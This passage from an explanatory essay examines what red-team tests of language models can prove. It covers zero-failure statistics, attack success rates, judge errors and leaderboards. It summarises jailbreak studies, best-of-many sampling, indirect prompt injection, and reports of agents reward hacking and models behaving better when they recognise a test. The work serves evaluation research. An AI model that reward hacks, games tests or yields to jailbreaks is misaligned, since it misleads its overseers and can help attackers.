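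Butler and Finelli also rejected a popular way around the problem, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computers vote on each answer. This makes a joint failure very unlikely only if the versions fail independently, and experiments had found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. A chatbot's refusal training and output filter may likewise both miss the same disguised request.

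Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, also writing in 1993, reached a similar limit by asking how far a record without failures should change someone's beliefs. Suppose a person starts with no view about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing. On their analysis, that person should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000. The equivalent formula for prompts is

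(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

which gives the chance that the next m prompts will all pass after n have passed, if every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start. After 520 clean prompts, the chance of 521 more is one half. Anyone who wants to claim more needs other grounds for confidence, such as a very simple design or a mathematical proof, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that even those could support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Developers of language models have less to fall back on, because a model's behaviour comes out of training and nobody has written it down line by line for a reviewer to inspect.

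### Weighing a clean run

The zero-failure bound puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but people deciding on a release usually want to know which of two situations they face, such as whether a new model is as risky as the old one or only half as risky. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a test run with no successful attacks should count in that choice. The paper is a single-author preprint from the research laboratory of APIsec, a security company. Kaur claims no new mathematics, and readers can check the main results with a calculator.

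Let q1 be the chance that one trial brings out harm if the model has elevated risk, and q0 the chance if its risk is acceptable. A clean run of n independent trials has probability (1 − q1)^n in the first case and (1 − q0)^n in the second. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

Λ = [(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n

The reader multiplies the ratio Λ by the prior odds that the model has elevated risk. A ratio close to 1 leaves the odds almost unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 makes elevated risk very unlikely.

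In Kaur's main example, elevated risk means a harm rate of 1% and acceptable risk means a rate of 0.5%. Each clean prompt multiplies the odds of elevated risk by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995, so 138 clean prompts reduce the odds to just under half. Someone who started at even odds would then put the chance of elevated risk at one in three. After 520 clean prompts, the odds are 0.073 times their starting value and the chance is about 7%. If both rates are ten times lower, however, 520 clean prompts multiply the odds by 0.77, and the same person moves only from 50% to 44%.

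The table gives Kaur's calculations of the number of clean prompts needed at several harm rates. The last two columns compare each rate with a rate half as high.

| Harm rate | To rule out the rate at 95% confidence | To halve the odds | To cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 138 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

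How far the odds that a model is unsafe should fall depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur supposes that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. A regulator who starts from even odds should then ask for a hundredfold reduction, which takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

The required number of prompts grows as harm gets rarer, so a fixed budget is only enough for harms above a certain rate. With 100,000 prompts, a clean run can halve the odds only if the harm rate is at least ln 2 / (100,000 × 0.5), or about 1.4 in 100,000. Below that rate, Kaur argues, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not claim that help with biological or nuclear weapons is that rare, since nobody has measured those rates well.

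The assumed budget may be low. OpenAI reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. With ten million prompts, the boundary would move to 1.4 in ten million. But finding ten million meaningfully different prompts would be much harder than getting the computing power to run them.

Changing the judge can also affect how large a test needs to be. If the judge counts borderline replies as failures, failures become more common and a smaller test can detect them. If that test finds none, readers still have to decide what the absence of borderline replies implies about dangerous ones.

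Setting Kaur's "acceptable" harm rate at zero instead of 0.5% would reduce the number of clean prompts needed to halve the odds only from 138 to 69. But the choice matters for severe harms, because a rate of 0.5% allows 5,000 failures in a million requests. If those failures were instructions for making a nerve agent, most people would reject both models, and evidence favouring the better one would not help much.

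Kaur writes that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times the evidence of one observed harm. At that rate, however, both results are evidence against elevated risk. A model with elevated risk would produce about five harmful replies in 520 and an acceptable one between two and three, so seeing only one cuts the odds of elevated risk to about 15% of what they were. Kaur notes this, but someone who read only the paper's abstract might think that a clean run could outweigh proof of a failure. Kaur agrees that a reproduced failure settles whether a model can produce a given output at all, and that a clean run is very weak evidence on that question.

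Kaur then applies the calculations to eight evaluation suites, ranging in size from XSTest, with 250 prompts, to a 2,100-question part of SafetyBench. Seven of the eight are large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% at 95% confidence, but none is large enough to rule out 0.1%. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would get through the largest suite without a failure 12% of the time, and through StrongREJECT's 313 prompts 73% of the time.

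Comparing the failure rates of two models takes more prompts than establishing an upper limit on the failure rate of one. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. With the eight suites, that chance ranges from 15% to 59%.

Kaur's audit is thin because it uses only the size of each suite. The harm rates are assumptions, and two of the suites do not measure harmful replies. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe ones that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. Kaur acknowledges both points but defends the comparison by arguing that developers cite all eight suites to support the same sort of claim. These objections do not affect the finding that suites of this size can rule out common failures but not rare ones, because it depends only on the arithmetic.

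### Telling safe models from unsafe ones

A trial in Kaur's formula can be a single prompt or a whole campaign in which an expert attacks a model for days, adjusting each attempt based on the last. Suppose such a campaign succeeds against 90% of models with elevated risk and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds of elevated risk fall to one ninth (0.1/0.9) of their previous value. A fixed benchmark with harm rates of 0.1% for elevated-risk models and 0.05% for acceptable ones would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to reduce the odds by the same factor.

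If the campaign instead succeeds against 90% of risky models and 85% of acceptable ones, one failure cuts the odds that the model is risky only to two thirds of their starting value. Five failures in a row cut them to 13%, which is still weaker evidence than one failure of the more selective campaign. If the campaign succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, its failure is no evidence of which kind the tester faced. The percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a real red team, but they show why frequent success alone does not make a red team's failures informative.

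According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, and ran all 1,500 against each of four models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. It found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but 448 for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

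The attacks worked against Grok and Gemini, which makes their failure against the other two models more meaningful. The random attacks alone produced 18 universal jailbreaks for Gemini. If each came from a different attack, 1.8% of the attacks succeeded, and 1,000 independent attacks on an equally weak model would almost always include at least one success. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the success rate of such random attacks.

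FAR.AI also puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for those two models above $14,200, the amount spent on the search that failed. That claim is too strong statistically. If every dollar had the same chance of success, the failed search would show, at 95% confidence, only that the average cost exceeds about $4,700, a third of the amount spent. That would be at least eighty times the $58 that FAR.AI reports for Grok, which is still a very large gap but smaller than the hundredfold in the title.

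The result also covers only part of what an attacker could try. FAR.AI did not test more complex and expensive attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and it says that it has not certified any model as secure. An attack that worked on 70% of requests in an area would not have counted as universal. Someone had already got past Claude Fable 5's safeguards. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*, the US government restricted the model on 12 June 2026, three days after its release, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak that allowed searches for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and worked with the government on a system to detect and block such attempts before restoring access on 1 July, four weeks before FAR.AI published its clean result.

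The clean result for GPT-5.6 Sol applies to the whole system, not to the model alone. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, the model refused only 59% of requests, while GPT-6 Astra later refused 91.5%. FAR.AI attributes the resistance of the two stronger systems to several independent layers of protection that an attacker would have had to defeat at the same time.

To use Kaur's formula properly, a red team has to know how often it succeeds against a model that has the problem. Kaur calls for a positive control, meaning a reference model known to have the dangerous ability, and reports that developers often build such models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them. A red team could also plant a flaw and see whether its testers find it. The measured rate would still be too high if the target behaved better when it recognised a test, which Bengio and colleagues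 say has become more common. Measuring how often a red team succeeds against acceptable models is harder still, because someone must first establish that those models are acceptable.

### Prompts that resemble each other, and attackers who search

All of these calculations assume independent trials. The authors of a benchmark often write a few templates and fill them in many ways, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse its siblings. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

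1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones. The rule of three then gives a limit of about 2% instead of 0.57%. Kaur cautions that this substitution is approximate and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

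A related difficulty arises when testers give a model the same prompt more than once. Kaur cites the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had drawn a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those replies were harmful. That number would matter most to users, because they receive individual replies.

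Trials of adaptive attacks are easy to overcount. An expert who sends 100 messages, each shaped by the previous reply, has run one trial, not 100 independent ones. For a second trial, Kaur would have a different person start again without seeing the first person's notes. Under this rule, a large red-teaming effort may amount to a handful of trials.

Random sampling is an even less realistic assumption. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 always gets past a model's safeguards. The average failure rate is then 0.01%, and a tester who tries 520 phrasings at random will miss it about 95% of the time. But an attacker who finds that phrasing can reuse it every time and post it online for others. The failure rate among real attacks could then approach 100%, even though the benchmark result was correct. The risk from deliberate attackers depends mostly on how much work it takes to find the first phrasing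 that works.

### How long it takes to break in

Testers can measure that work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. AISI's experts broke the first in 10 minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. For the second, they had to invent a universal jailbreak, which took more than seven hours. The two attacks drew out forbidden answers at similar rates, so a report saying only that both succeeded would have left out a fortyfold difference in effort. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

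The time AISI needs to jailbreak a model has not risen steadily in its more recent results. The Decoder reports that AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team, the time for the latest models ranges from about 30 minutes to about five hours, depending on the company. It also varies by type of request within a single model, because a developer may have put most of its effort into preventing biological misuse. AISI found that a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097), so a developer cannot assume that a more capable successor will be harder to break.

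Hours are an imperfect measure of attack effort. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that when a system refused a request, AISI's testers used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts until it gave them a recipe for a lethal mixture. An hour with such a tool is hardly comparable to an hour of typing prompts by hand. The testers also bring tricks from earlier jobs, and a public jailbreak can reduce the work from hours to minutes without any change in the system, as in AISI's 10-minute result.

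A single measured time also depends partly on luck. If the chance of success were the same in every hour, one break after seven hours would give a 95% confidence interval for the average time of about two hours to more than 270. On the same assumption, two equally strong systems would show a gap of fortyfold or more in a given direction about once in 41 comparisons. The factor of 40 is therefore imprecise, but the gap AISI found probably reflects a real difference, particularly since the testers could explain why the first system was broken so quickly.

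A report of a search that finds nothing also needs to include how much effort went into it. Anthropic ran two large challenges to its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen a Claude model's inputs and outputs. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months looking for a universal jailbreak, a single jailbreak that would unlock answers to all ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. None succeeded, but the prototype refused so many harmless requests that it was impractical to deploy. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a less restrictive version to the public for a week. During that week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on eight questions. Four of them got through every level, one with a universal jailbreak.

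The earlier result still has value despite the public challenge. If hours are treated like prompts, the rule of three turns 3,000 unsuccessful hours into a limit of about one success per 1,000 hours, and one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is well within that limit. The comparison is rough because the two systems and the two groups of people differed. The earlier result justified the belief that finding a universal jailbreak would take a lot of work, which turned out to be right, but it never justified believing that none existed. Public challenges also attract people with ideas that the developer's regular testers lack.

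A developer needs to know whether breaking the safeguards takes more work than a likely attacker would put in. Several hours of expert time may deter someone acting on impulse, but would be a minor obstacle for a government. Once one person has done the work and published the result, later attackers can simply copy it until the developer notices and blocks it. A time-to-break figure is therefore incomplete without an estimate of how soon the developer would detect a new jailbreak.

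### What testers can see

A null result also depends on the testers' access. In most outside tests, they have black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs and see outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, contrast this with white-box and outside-the-box access. White-box access lets testers examine and alter the model's weights and internal calculations. Outside-the-box access gives them materials such as training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

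White-box access makes the search for attacks more efficient. Testers can use the model's gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes, to calculate which edits to a prompt are promising instead of guessing. They can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to check for dangerous knowledge that it normally refuses to share, and examine its internal workings for signs of behaviour that no prompt has yet brought out. Documentation of the training data and of problems the developer has already seen helps testers decide where to look. Casper and colleagues conclude that audit reports should state what access the auditors had, since readers cannot interpret the findings otherwise.

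In Kaur's formula, better access makes a red team more likely to find a problem that exists, so its failure to find one is more informative. But better access may also make the team more likely to succeed against models that are reasonably safe in normal use. The UK AI Security Institute notes that anyone with a model's weights can easily remove its trained refusals. A white-box attack on refusals would therefore succeed against nearly every current model and do little to distinguish one from another. White-box testing is more informative about abilities. If experts fine-tune a model for a dangerous task and it still cannot do it, that is much better evidence that the model lacks the ability than any number of refusals.

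The usual objection to wider access is that it creates security risks. If a company gives outsiders its weights, someone could steal them from those outsiders and would then have a model without safeguards. Training data and internal documents may also contain trade secrets. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, partly because it carries fewer of these risks. The same black-box test also works on models with quite different internal designs, and its results show how the system actually behaves.

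Casper and colleagues anticipate the security objection and propose ways to widen access without handing over the weights. A developer could let auditors run gradient calculations or fine-tuning through a restricted interface, or invite them to work on its premises, on machines they cannot copy from. Contracts could add penalties for disclosure, as they do for financial auditors. These measures reduce the risk of theft, but some danger from insiders remains, and the developer would control much of the equipment the auditors depend on.

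The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls black-box access the minimum an auditor needs and leaves open when an audit requires more. That should depend on the claim being tested. If testers put in a realistic amount of effort, black-box testing of the finished product can support a claim about what an ordinary customer could extract from it, but not a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability or would be harmless if stolen.

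Testers also need access to the version that users will receive. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but The Decoder reports that AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The outside testers therefore had no attack results, successful or failed, for the system that users received.

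## What an attack success rate measures

Most red-team campaigns produce some successes and many failures, which testers often sum up as an attack success rate. If the rate is 65% for one model and 40% for another, most readers will conclude that the first model is less safe. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), who all work at Microsoft, argue that such numbers often don't support that conclusion. They accept that red teaming can be useful simply for finding examples of failure, but they criticize how testers turn the results into rates and compare them.

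Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack success rates to the results of a drug trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of those on the standard one. These figures describe only the patients in the trial. To claim that the new treatment is better, doctors have to generalise to other patients and decide that three-year survival matters more than side effects or cost, for example. If one figure gave survival after two years and the other after three, nobody would accept the comparison, no matter how many patients took part. They find that such mismatched comparisons are common in red teaming.

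### The quantity behind the rate

A reported attack success rate estimates an underlying probability of success. That probability has a definite value only once the testers have settled four things, which together make the threat model precise enough for statistics.

To measure an attack success rate, evaluators need a success criterion, such as a usable phishing email or any reply that isn't a refusal. They need a distribution of goals, meaning which harmful requests the attacker might make and how often each comes up. They must also set the attack conditions, such as the attacker's access and budget, and whether the attacker may develop the attack on the target itself or only on another model. Finally, they need a rule for combining attempts. If an attacker tries 50 times to get a phishing email and succeeds once, the goal is met under a rule that requires only one success across all tries,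 but usually unmet under a rule that scores a single try.

The actual test uses a finite list of prompts to approximate the distribution of goals and a judge to approximate the success criterion, and either approximation can be poor.

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of rates meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that a difference between the underlying probabilities would be evidence for the claim at issue. Measurement validity requires that each rate accurately measures its underlying probability. If testers defined harmful replies as those containing the word "hibiscus", a judge could identify them without error, but the resulting rates, though accurate, would be useless as a measure of safety.

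Running more attacks does not help with either condition. It narrows the confidence interval, but that interval reflects only sampling error, and the success rate may still measure the wrong thing.

### Best of many tries

In the jailbreaking papers that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss, the rate is usually the share of goals met, despite the name. It therefore depends heavily on how many tries each goal gets. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

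1 − (1 − p)^K

With a 1% chance per try, 392 tries bring the chance of success to 98%.

In a published comparison, Huang and colleagues tested two jailbreak methods on a version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, using 100 harmful requests. They reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for an established one, and concluded that theirs was more effective. The established method adds text to the request and refines that text over 500 steps. Huang and colleagues took one reply to the final version. Their own method keeps the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. They took eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per request, and an automatic scorer chose the most promising one for the judge.

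The 0.89 is therefore roughly the chance that the best of 392 replies is harmful, and the 0.31 is the chance that a single reply is. The new method may still be better, but these two numbers don't establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have given the established method 392 tries, using versions of the added text from different steps.

They then checked whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable by collecting 49 replies to each request at each setting. For the model in the original comparison, the chance that a single reply succeeded stayed near 0.2 except at the most random settings, but the chance that at least one of 49 succeeded rose as the settings became more random.

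This can happen because the same average may hide very different patterns. Suppose 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The success rate is 20% for one try and still 20% for 49. If instead every request has a 20% chance on every try, the rate for one try is again 20%, but after 49 tries it is almost 100%. More randomness moved the model some way towards this second pattern, since fewer requests had practically no chance of success. (In a smaller version of the model, the rate for single replies rose more clearly as well.)

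In another experiment, plain requests repeated many times succeeded almost as often as the best jailbreak method. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, counting a goal as met if any of about 50 attempts succeeded, but their baseline gave each plain request only one try. Chouldechova and colleagues gave each of the same 160 requests 50 tries on the smaller Llama 2 model, with its outputs set to be very random. The success rate was 0.83. In the original study, the best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others had scored below 0.6.

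The two studies used different judges, so the 0.83 and the 0.88 are not strictly comparable. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that a complicated method adds much until its inventors show that it beats asking the same question repeatedly. Chouldechova and colleagues want papers on new jailbreaks to include this baseline.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Even when two rates combine attempts in the same way, the judge may distort them. Let a be the true share of harmful replies. The judge's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. The harmful replies contribute TPR·a to the reported rate. The harmless ones make up the remaining 1 − a and contribute FPR·(1 − a). On average, then,

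E(rate) = TPR·a + FPR·(1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two equally safe systems, A and B, that each reply harmfully half the time. The judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly. With A, it flags 76% of harmful replies and 16% of harmless ones, so the expected attack success rate is 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. With B, it flags 90% of harmful replies and 30% of harmless ones, so the expected rate is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. These rates make B look much less safe, although the only difference is in the judge's mistakes.

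Judges treat real models differently. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe reply for harm, which rarely happened with other models. In their results, the choice of judge also reversed the ranking of two later Claude models. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. Other researchers have found that language models acting as judges favour their own output, and that some judges count a jailbreak as successful when it only confuses the target into making things up.

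If testers know how often the judge errs, they can rearrange the equation to recover the true share:

a = (rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system A, this is (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5, and for system B it is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), which is also 0.5. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction matters most when harmful replies are rare. Suppose a judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 4% flags 60 of 1,000 replies. The corrected share is (0.06 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04), or about 2.3%. That is about 23 harmful replies, so most of the 60 flags were false alarms.

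Testers can estimate the judge's error rates by having experts label a sample of replies, but the sample has to be large. If the 4% came from eight false alarms among 200 harmless replies, the 95% interval for the false positive rate would run from about 2% to 8%, and the corrected share could be anything from zero to about 5%. Testers would also need separate samples for each model and each kind of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues report that jailbreaking studies rarely check their judges this way.

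Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of a perfectly safe model's replies, independently each time. If a goal counts as met when the judge flags any of 392 replies, the model will appear to fail on 98% of goals. Real judges probably repeat their mistakes on similar replies, which would reduce the effect. But any test that keeps the worst-looking of many replies will also tend to pick out those the judge gets wrong.

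### Prompts that ask for nothing harmful

Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. With one try each and no jailbreak, 31% to 52% of the requests succeeded, depending on the model, and in some categories 80% to 94% did. So either the models were very unsafe or many of the requests were harmless.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. In the category for adult content, one asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how the subscription model of adult websites works. They also compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's policy from the time of the study. Answering was clearly prohibited for one request, borderline for seven, and clearly acceptable for two. Many of the ten began with "Can you", so a model could answer by saying it could help, without helping.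 Chu and colleagues had concluded that political requests had the highest success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 even though OpenAI prohibited them. Chouldechova and colleagues call this conclusion misleading.

Some arithmetic shows how harmless prompts inflate a rate. If a share h of the prompts is harmless, and the model answers all of those and the judge counts every answer as a success, the rate becomes

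h + (1 − h)a

where a is now the success rate on the prompts that are really harmful. Take two models with true rates of 5% and 20%. If 30% of the prompts are harmless, the reported rates are 33.5% and 44%. Both models look dangerous, and a fourfold difference between them has shrunk to a factor of 1.3. A model could also improve its score by refusing to discuss dating apps, which would make it less useful and no safer.

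The 0.83 success rate for repeating plain requests comes from these same prompts, so it overstates how easily the model gives harmful help. It still works as a baseline for the 17 jailbreak methods, because Chu and colleagues tested them on the same prompts.

Comparisons between types of harm have a related problem. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that nobody calibrates the difficulty of prompts across categories, so the prompts in one category may be much harder than those in another. If a model fails more often in one category, the prompts may be the reason.

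### Four percentages on one website

On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) announced the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how leading models perform on safety tests. It covers 17 benchmarks, 12 of them developed with the chipmaker Nvidia, and also reports on the company's public red-teaming competitions. Its percentages look alike but measure different things. The table gives one low score for each of four measurements.

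| Measurement | What the percentage counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| November competition | Users' messages that broke the model's safeguards | GPT-6.1 Terra, 0.3% |
| Chemical misuse safeguards | Chance of a break within one attempt | GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.4% |
| Indirect prompt injection | Chance of a break within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% |
| Reward hacking | Runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% |

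In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something that an AI agent will read during a task, such as a web page. iAfrica reports figures for this benchmark ranging from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the 15 attacks were independent, these would correspond to about 0.16% and 17% per attack. Gemini's 2.3% therefore can't be ranked as better or worse than GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% for chemical misuse. The reward hacking rate isn't an attack success rate, because the agent cheats without an attacker.

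GPT-6.2 Astra had an attack success rate of 2.9% for biological misuse, twice its rate for chemical misuse. The two benchmarks use the same unit, but the higher rate would show that its biological safeguards are weaker only if the prompts and attacks in both were equally hard to resist.

### 5.7 million attempts

Gray Swan's newest competition ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. The company counts each user message as an attempt, and 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts. Of these, 157,308 broke a model's safeguards, for an overall success rate of 2.8%. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest model to break, at 0.3%, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL the easiest, at 11.4%.

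The tracker's summary lists 26 tested models, but its ranking covers 24, and the summary doesn't explain the difference. Gray Swan may have left two models out of the ranking, in which case the overall rate could include models with rates outside the published range of 0.3% to 11.4%.

If each message to GPT-6.1 Terra had an independent 0.3% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 500 messages would be 1 − 0.997^500, or about 78%. For Nemotron, 20 messages would give a 91% chance. The 38-fold difference in their per-message success rates would matter much less against a persistent attacker, who would eventually break either model.

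However, the messages in the competition were not independent trials with equal chances. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of producing a break, someone who sent 100 of them would find at least one break 94% of the time. The contestants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, yet only 1,179 of them, or 26%, found any break. Some of the other 74% may have given up after a few messages, but contestants must also have differed greatly in skill. Those who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each, which suggests that people who found a working trick used it repeatedly.

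Skill varied on Gray Swan's platform. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the top performer on the original version was a Melbourne lawyer with a talent for tricking models, and that the company relaunched the platform in October with easier challenges for beginners. Messages within a conversation also depend on one another, so under Kaur's rule for adaptive attacks, a whole conversation would count as one trial.

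These differences can greatly change the answer for 500 messages. Suppose one contestant in ten has a 3% chance with every message against GPT-6.1 Terra and the rest have no chance. The average is still 0.3% per message. After 500 messages each, almost all of the skilled contestants and none of the others will have succeeded, so about 10% of contestants will have a break, far below 78%. In general, if contestants differ but each one's chance stays constant, treating them as identical overstates how many will succeed. Learning has the opposite effect, since someone who improves with practice will do better over 500 messages than their early failures suggest. The competition's overall figures are not enough to determine which effect is larger.

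The comparison between models also depends on who attacked which one. If the best contestants spent most of their time on the hardest models, the per-message rates would make those models look weaker than they are. If they instead focused on easy breaks of weak models, the gap between the models would look too large. Gray Swan keeps the models anonymous during its competitions, which prevents contestants from choosing a target by its reputation, but they may still notice which ones break quickly. The overall 2.8% would also rise if contestants sent more of their messages to weak models.

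Gray Swan (2025) reported 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts, about 3.4%, in an earlier contest run with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. The fall from that rate to 2.8% does not show that models have become slightly safer, because the earlier contest had different models and contestants and targeted 44 specific harmful behaviours by AI agents. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that developers have made their models substantially more robust since the company's first contest in 2024. He may well be right, but contestants have also had time to get better, and comparing the two rates cannot separate one change from the other.

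Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, in Forbes's Bosnian edition, reports that Gray Swan's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It also published that an Nvidia model was the easiest to break, despite its partnership with Nvidia. These ties are a good reason for others to check Gray Swan's numbers, though they don't suggest that the numbers are wrong.

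Even a perfectly measured rate for one model would not give an attacker's overall chance of getting help. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. When many models could provide the same harmful help, the weakest safeguards among them matter more than the average.

### Tracking one system over time

A developer that doesn't need to rank models can still use rough rates to help judge whether its latest version is harder to break than the previous one. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, acknowledge that a rate belongs to one session and may not be reproduced in another run, but suggest that repeated runs can give a "ball park value" as a benchmark. They also warn against comparing different applications on a vaguely defined rate, since a bank's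 chatbot, for example, needs prompts about banking.

The equation for judge error supports this reply, up to a point. If the developer keeps the prompts, the attacks, the number of tries and the judge the same, and the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both versions, the difference between the two rates is

(TPR − FPR) × (a₁ − a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the true rates for the old and new versions. As long as the judge flags harmful replies more often than harmless ones, the reported rate will on average move in the right direction. The size of the change can still mislead. With the judge from the earlier example (a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 4%), a reported fall from 14% to 6% looks like an improvement of a little over half. The corrected rates are 11.6% and 2.3%, a fall of four fifths.

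But repeating a procedure does not guarantee a valid comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which a developer's staff include the benchmark in the new version's training data without the testers knowing, which improves its score. The judge's mistakes may also change, for instance if the new version writes longer replies or declines requests in a different style. A developer can guard against both problems by drawing fresh prompts of the same kind for each version and having experts recheck a sample of the judge's decisions.

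Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. This protects later comparisons, but it also prevents outsiders from reading the prompts, which is how Chouldechova and colleagues discovered that many of Chu and colleagues' requests were harmless. Independent reviewers could inspect the prompts in confidence. Records of every attempt's result would also let other researchers recalculate a rate under a different rule. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the existing logs lacked enough detail.

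## Why test results may not hold in use

An attack success rate may be accurate for the prompts and attackers in a test and still predict poorly what happens after release. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading a safety evaluation as biologists read a paper in a journal club, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. A paper might claim that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein because treated cells contain less of it, but the treated cells might instead be breaking the protein down faster. Similarly, a tester observes a model on particular inputs in a particular setting, while a regulator wants to know how the released system will behave with everyone who uses it.

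People use a system under many conditions, such as short chats, long chats and coding with tools. If w_c is the share of use under condition c, and r_c is the rate of harm under that condition, the overall rate in use is

Σ w_c r_c

where the sum covers every condition. Suppose testers try only short chats and correctly find that 0.1% of them end in harm. After release, 5% of chats turn out to be long ones, which end in harm 10% of the time. The overall rate is then 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or about 0.6%, six times what the testers found.

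A forecast can therefore fail because the shares differ between test and use, because the rates change after the test, or because the harm never appears in any single interaction and so is left out of the sum. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, as saying that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of the test.

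### Attackers respond to the defence

Attackers look for the conditions under which a system fails and then use them as often as they can, so those conditions make up a larger share of use than they otherwise would. A test with a fixed list of old attacks does not capture this behavior.

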